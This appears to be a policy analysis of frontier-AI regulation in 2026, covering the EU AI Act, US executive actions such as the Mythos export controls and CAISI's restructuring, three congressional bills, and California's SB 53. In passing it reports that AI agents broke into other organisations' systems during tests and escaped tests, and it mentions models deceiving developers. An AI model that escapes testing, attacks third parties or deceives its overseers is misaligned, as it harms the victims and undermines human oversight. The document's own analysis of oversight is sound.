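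Negotiation was a reasonable way to settle much of the code, since ordinary citizens would have little to add on how a company should document an adversarial test. They could have contributed more on whether companies should have to check their models for large-scale discrimination, because the answer depends on how much people care about the harm as well as on how easily testers can measure it. A citizen panel could have considered that question in a few weekends, and the drafters could then have weighed its conclusions against two identical lobbying papers.

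### A law from before ChatGPT

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI by use. It would have banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as hiring and policing, and required chatbots to disclose that they were AI. It had no rules for a model that could do thousands of different things.

OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, while the EU's institutions were still negotiating. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes how large technology companies, with support from major member states, lobbied to limit rules for the underlying models. Negotiators agreed on the new chapter in December 2023, after a 36-hour session, and left much of the detail to the code. Corporate Europe Observatory considers this a severe dilution. Leaving the detail to the code also had an advantage, because officials can revise a code much faster than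 the EU can amend a law.

The office's powers took effect 44 months after ChatGPT's release. Even at the slower pace of 2019 to 2025, the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish would grow nearly eightyfold in that time. The legislature took only 13 months to agree on rules for a kind of product that its original bill did not cover. Most of the remaining delay was planned to give companies and officials time to prepare.

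A later set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, delayed other parts of the Act. The high-risk rules, originally due to apply in August 2026, will now apply from December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, explains that the delay allows time for technical standards and other support that companies need to comply. The amendments also added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

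The dates for the general-purpose model rules did not change. These rules, which negotiators added late, are already in force, but companies will not have to follow the high-risk rules at the centre of the 2021 proposal until more than six years after the Commission wrote them. The high-risk rules depend on detailed standards for many industries, and those standards were late. The frontier rules needed only one code, which was ten weeks late.

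### Changing the rules without a new law

The Commission can change the computing threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. In July 2026 the threshold was still 10^25. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more companies, which is difficult for a small office to manage. Raising it would let staff concentrate on frontier models, but would also exempt capable models trained with less computation. The power to designate individual models is a better way to cover those than any single threshold.

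The AI Office can also organise a revision of the code. This needs no vote in parliament, but the companies would again have to agree to sign. If they refused, the Commission could make a code generally binding through an implementing act, which must involve the member states.

The Act's scientific panel may turn out to be the most useful of these mechanisms. It has 60 independent experts and first met in the summer of 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel can send the Commission a formal alert about a model, which can lead to an evaluation or to a designation below the threshold. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company on its behalf, an option the United Nations panel lacked when it had to rely on the evidence others chose to share about the Hugging Face break-in.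 The Commission can refuse, however, and any request must give the company time to answer.

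## US federal oversight of frontier models in 2026

No US law requires a company to get approval before releasing an AI model. But in June 2026, federal officials forced two frontier models off the public market and persuaded another developer to hold back a third. They acted mostly in private, within three months of the announcement that had alarmed them, and used powers Congress had granted for other purposes. By December, members of Congress had drafted three bills that would put a regulator in charge instead.

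### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos, and said it was too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The federal government had no system for dealing with such a model, as the local broadcaster KQ2 reported. Until then the Trump administration had mostly wanted to keep regulators away from AI. Bullock (2026) recalls in *Congress Should Do Something* that officials had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and trying to override state safety laws.

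The government began by expanding voluntary testing to more companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024. On May 5 it announced new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then the White House was reportedly considering whether to require clearance before new models are released.

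President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. An earlier draft had reportedly provided for a 90-day review of new models. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Bloomberg Government article by two members of Congress, says the final order asked developers to submit them voluntarily for 30 days. The FDA also has 30 days to block a drug's first trial in humans. Testers can learn a good deal in that time about a known danger, such as hacking ability. They would have more trouble with a danger nobody had thought to test for, but another 60 days might not help much.

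The order came two months after the announcement, which is very fast for a new government policy, partly because it created no new duty for companies. It stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

### Two models withdrawn, one delayed

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had released publicly. Officials were concerned that people could get around the models' guardrails, KQ2 reported, and the controls forced Anthropic to pull both. Export controls normally limit what foreigners can obtain, but Americans lost access too, presumably because a company cannot easily check the nationality of everyone who uses its model.

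A small group of senior officials shaped the government's response. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* repeats Politico's list of those who weighed in when the White House first dealt with Mythos, including the Treasury and Commerce secretaries, the national cyber director and several White House aides. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Amazon's contact for its concerns about safety at Anthropic was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing.

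Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also builds competing models. Its concerns may have been well founded, but a company with that much at stake could take them directly to a cabinet secretary, while smaller rivals and ordinary users had no obvious place to send theirs.

On June 26, two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of releasing it to everyone as planned. It had told the government about the partners' participation. Sam Altman wrote that the limited release was "bad news" and that the government had requested it. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

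That 12-day delay was a small drawback if it gave the partners time to find and repair weaknesses that the model could exploit. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models is harder to judge because outsiders have not seen the evidence behind it. It was temporary, since Anthropic was selling a newer Fable model to the public by November.

### The framework, the accord and the deadlines

The June order also called for a framework for evaluating new models. CBS News reported on August 3 that the framework was ready and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The official who confirmed this gave no details about its contents.

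Ten weeks later, the public still could not read the document. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models it covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters greatly to Britain because a secret American restriction could end the UK AI Security Institute's voluntary access to unreleased models.

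Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In September Trump asked leading AI companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing", and six of them signed a voluntary accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In October he created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

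The accord had no dates until the task force met the companies in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company agreed to do:

- by December 31, 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls;
- by January 31, 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

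These deadlines are short, and publishing them at least lets journalists ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies are also due to hire auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors would presumably check. Since each company chooses its own auditor and writes its own standards, the arrangement has the weaknesses of the FAA's delegation to Boeing, without a regulator that can take the authority back.

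### Licensing in all but name?

Critics call the system de facto licensing. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the administration's steps together created a licence, though no single step did. The administration decided what standards the models had to meet, who could use them early and when the public could have them. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI could hardly treat a request from the same officials as optional.

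The administration responds that participation is voluntary, and the June order explicitly disclaims licensing. A White House official told CNN that the president's team was working "to balance innovation and security in AI policymaking". Officials could add that the GPT-5.6 delay was short and that OpenAI agreed to it.

The critics have the stronger argument. Companies knew that the government was willing to pull a model from the market, so even a polite request carried an implicit threat. In one respect, the arrangement was worse than licensing, because no public law entitled AI companies to the clear standards, deadlines and explanations that the FDA gives drug companies.

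An appeal would also have been difficult. The main export-control statute, passed in 2018, exempts decisions under it from ordinary court review, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. It also exempts them from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and take comments. These exemptions make more sense for stopping a shipment of missile parts than for deciding which software the American public may use.

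Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he worries mainly about abuse. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Conner points out that, under secret rules, officials could approve one party's national committee for early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other's. There is no evidence that they did this, but it would be hard to find out without published criteria or reasons.

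He wants the government to keep the power to act, and proposes that Congress give the president clear but temporary authority to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. These protections would not delay the first order much, because an official can sign it and publish the reasons a week later.

### What happened to CAISI

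CAISI is the government body best equipped to give such reasons, but it lost much of its public role in the same months. In June, officials told it to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the administration carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reviews had stopped.

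CAISI's leadership was also unstable. The Associated Press reported on November 8 that its director was hired and fired within days in April (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). A replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has since also served as acting director. CAISI has roughly 30 staff and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

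The Associated Press also quoted two former officials who said that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Around this time, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

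Some people think the move could help by giving CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. That is plausible, since a test result is of little use if decision-makers never see it. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that such institutions should rely on nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

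The halt to publication is probably more damaging than the change in who supervises the staff. The British institute is also part of a government, but it publishes its findings, so outsiders can check them. If CAISI's findings were softened, nobody outside the government could tell.

Officials also disagreed over whether the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and already works with CAISI, should do the testing. CNN reported that some favoured this, while others said that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, so it could clearly help test a model like Mythos. But it would be an odd choice to explain the results to the public or to test for problems unrelated to espionage.

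All these changes were easy to make because no statute sets out CAISI's duties, as Transformer notes. An administration can silence CAISI with an instruction, without the congressional vote that was needed to close the Office of Technology Assessment.

### Three bills to replace the improvised system

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with four other members (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, was still a discussion draft.

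All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). They differ mainly in how much the government would do itself.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
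| How the government can block a model | Emergency order | Refusal of approval before release | Commerce secretary can block release or issue an emergency order |
| Binding safety standards | No federal safety standards | Approval required for each advanced model | Government sets standards that models must meet |

Hashim and colleagues think SAFE is the strongest proposal. It would have models tested before a company uses them internally as well as before public release, so it would cover the period of internal use, when the summer's accidents happened. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A company whose agent broke into someone else's servers could then expect to pay for the damage, which gives it a reason to be careful even when officials aren't monitoring it.

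SAFE goes further than the others on AI that helps build its own successors. It would let CAISI require companies to maintain meaningful human oversight and to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on development inputs. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be fairly easy to check, but limits on capabilities would be much harder because estimates of what AI agents can do at work already differ more than thirtyfold depending on whose tasks the testers use.

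MONITOR comes closest to the FDA model. It would also write the administration's present practice into law by requiring companies to get approval before release. Having that requirement in statute could be an improvement for companies, even if the standard were strict.

### The emergency powers and the 18-month wait

The July version of FRONTIER has the most detailed emergency power. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This roughly means a risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

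A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new one. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

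This version would also make the procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June, the Commerce Department could not have used export controls against Fable on that ground. Officials might have claimed another ground, but a judge could have asked whether it was genuine.

The expiry dates are a good feature. The FAA could keep the 737 MAX grounded until Boeing showed it was safe, whereas under FRONTIER the government would have to renew its case every three months. That seems about right for AI, because by then defenders may have fixed the weaknesses, or an equally capable model may be available elsewhere.

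A high threshold for emergencies excludes smaller incidents, though. An agent that breaks into one company and steals a few files causes far less than $1 billion in damage. A regulator would need ordinary powers to make the developer fix the problem, and these would take longer to come into effect. FRONTIER's July version gives the regulator 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, on the companies' safety frameworks, the licensing of private verifiers, and which changes to a model count as substantial. At the 2026 pace, the length of tasks that AI agents can finish would triple in 180 days.

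SAFE would take even longer. Hashim and colleagues report that the commerce secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. In that time, AI agents' time horizons would grow 32-fold at the 2026 pace, and about sixfold even at the slower pace of earlier years.

Some of that wait is hard to avoid, since a regulator has to hire evaluators and write standards, and companies need to know them. But CAISI already tests models under voluntary agreements, so Congress could make those tests compulsory in the first months and add the standards later. The early tests would be rougher, but still better than giving an emergency power to officials who can't reliably tell when to use it.

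None of the bills was close to passing. Each will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a House and Senate under Democratic control, and the president could veto any that pass. Congress could still build on these bills later, as it did with earlier drafts of the 1938 and 1962 drug laws.

### The public's part

The executive actions gave the public no formal role. Companies attended the August meeting on the framework and the December meeting on deadlines, while the public learned about both meetings from the press.

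FRONTIER would improve on this in conventional ways. The regulator would have to publish its proposed rules and accept comments, and anyone could read the companies' safety frameworks, shortened versions of their yearly audits, and a register of developers. This would help researchers and journalists. But the people who comment on technical rules are mostly lawyers and lobbyists, and the large consultation on the European code of practice did little for participants who lacked the companies' access.

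Unlike the White House, SAFE's sponsors asked for advice before finishing their text. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Beyer as saying they were seeking input from "experts and safety leaders". No sponsor of the three bills has made a point of consulting a citizen panel. This is a missed opportunity for SAFE in particular, because how fast AI should be allowed to improve is partly a question about what people want, which would suit a citizens' assembly.

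Organised groups have been more vocal. On September 16 a coalition ranging from Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and no override of stronger state laws (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). SAFE meets nearly all of these demands, but the letter may have had little influence on it because similar ideas were already circulating.

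### Open weights, capture and competition

One objection to any federal system is that it cannot control open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and American evaluators will not be working on site at those companies.

This limits what the bills can achieve, but they could still help. Open-weight models trail closed ones by some months on hacking tasks, so an order to hold back a dangerous closed model would give banks and hospitals time to repair their systems. This would help only if they used the time, so the order should also give the people who defend computer networks early access to the model.

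A second worry is capture. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than FRONTIER and said it would arguably make dangerous releases legally harder to stop. Lawmakers should be especially suspicious when a company that warns of catastrophe drafts limits on the government's power to prevent one, even though companies are entitled to propose laws and their engineers know things that congressional staff do not.

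Private verifiers raise a similar worry. Under FRONTIER's July version, each of the largest developers would hire its own verifier, which would want its contract renewed. The regulator would license the verifiers, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finding it, and GAO would examine the verifiers' independence every year. These safeguards are better than those in the December accord, but they do not remove the verifier's incentive to please the developer.

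Government testing avoids that problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed framework, points out that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. It adds that a testing requirement constrains laboratories only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to test. CAISI has a staff of 30, or about six people per laboratory if all of them did testing. SAFE would need much more money than CAISI has now, as well as protection from the White House, because evaluators who are independent of the companies may still be under pressure from the president.

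*House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, a release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, notes that the administration has long argued that heavy restrictions could make American AI less competitive. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, replies in the same release that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", but this analogy is weak evidence. The effect on competitiveness depends on the rule. A 30-day review takes up only a small part of a lead of several months over Chinese laboratories, and the July version of FRONTIER exempts small firms from its heaviest duties. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would have to hire a verifier.

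Secret and unpredictable rules also make it hard for companies to plan a launch, since the decision might come from any of several officials. A published system with deadlines could therefore be better for American companies than what they had in 2026. The objection is much stronger against SAFE's power to limit the growth of capabilities. If SAFE used that power firmly and China did not slow down, the American lead could disappear within a year. Supporters would have to argue that the danger justifies this risk, or that the limits should depend on an agreement with China.

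### California's first year with SB 53

California already has a law for frontier developers, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not give the state power to test a model or delay its release.

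The law has evidently not been a heavy burden on the largest developers, which published frameworks and kept releasing powerful models throughout the year. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to signs of a consensus on requiring companies to adopt and publish such frameworks.

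Publication also lets outsiders hold a company to its commitments. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework. The dispute showed a weakness in the law, since companies write their own rules and can make them vague. But without SB 53, breaking such a commitment could have embarrassed the company but not led to a legal penalty.

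The summer's break-ins exposed a bigger weakness in the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that their definition of a critical safety incident generally requires actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, although it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An agent that escapes a test and breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone might therefore not count, even though this is the sort of near miss a regulator most needs to hear about. FRONTIER's July version is better on this point because it lists loss of control as an incident whether or not harm follows.

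The same version would have stopped states from imposing new duties of this kind on developers, and was aimed at SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. Bullock had objected to an even broader override in the Great American AI Act, the draft from which FRONTIER grew. He thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but worse than nothing if it overrode state AI laws. The three bills now before Congress are closer to his position, since none would override stronger state laws. Developers can fairly complain that they may have to follow several sets of rules, but so far the state laws are very similar.

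In its September letter, the coalition told senators that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into whether companies were keeping their safety commitments. The coalition had reason to put this forcefully because it was campaigning for a stronger law, but SB 53 had already been in force for more than eight months. California's emergency services office does not have to publish its first summary of incident reports until 2027, so Californians had no official count during the year of the break-ins.
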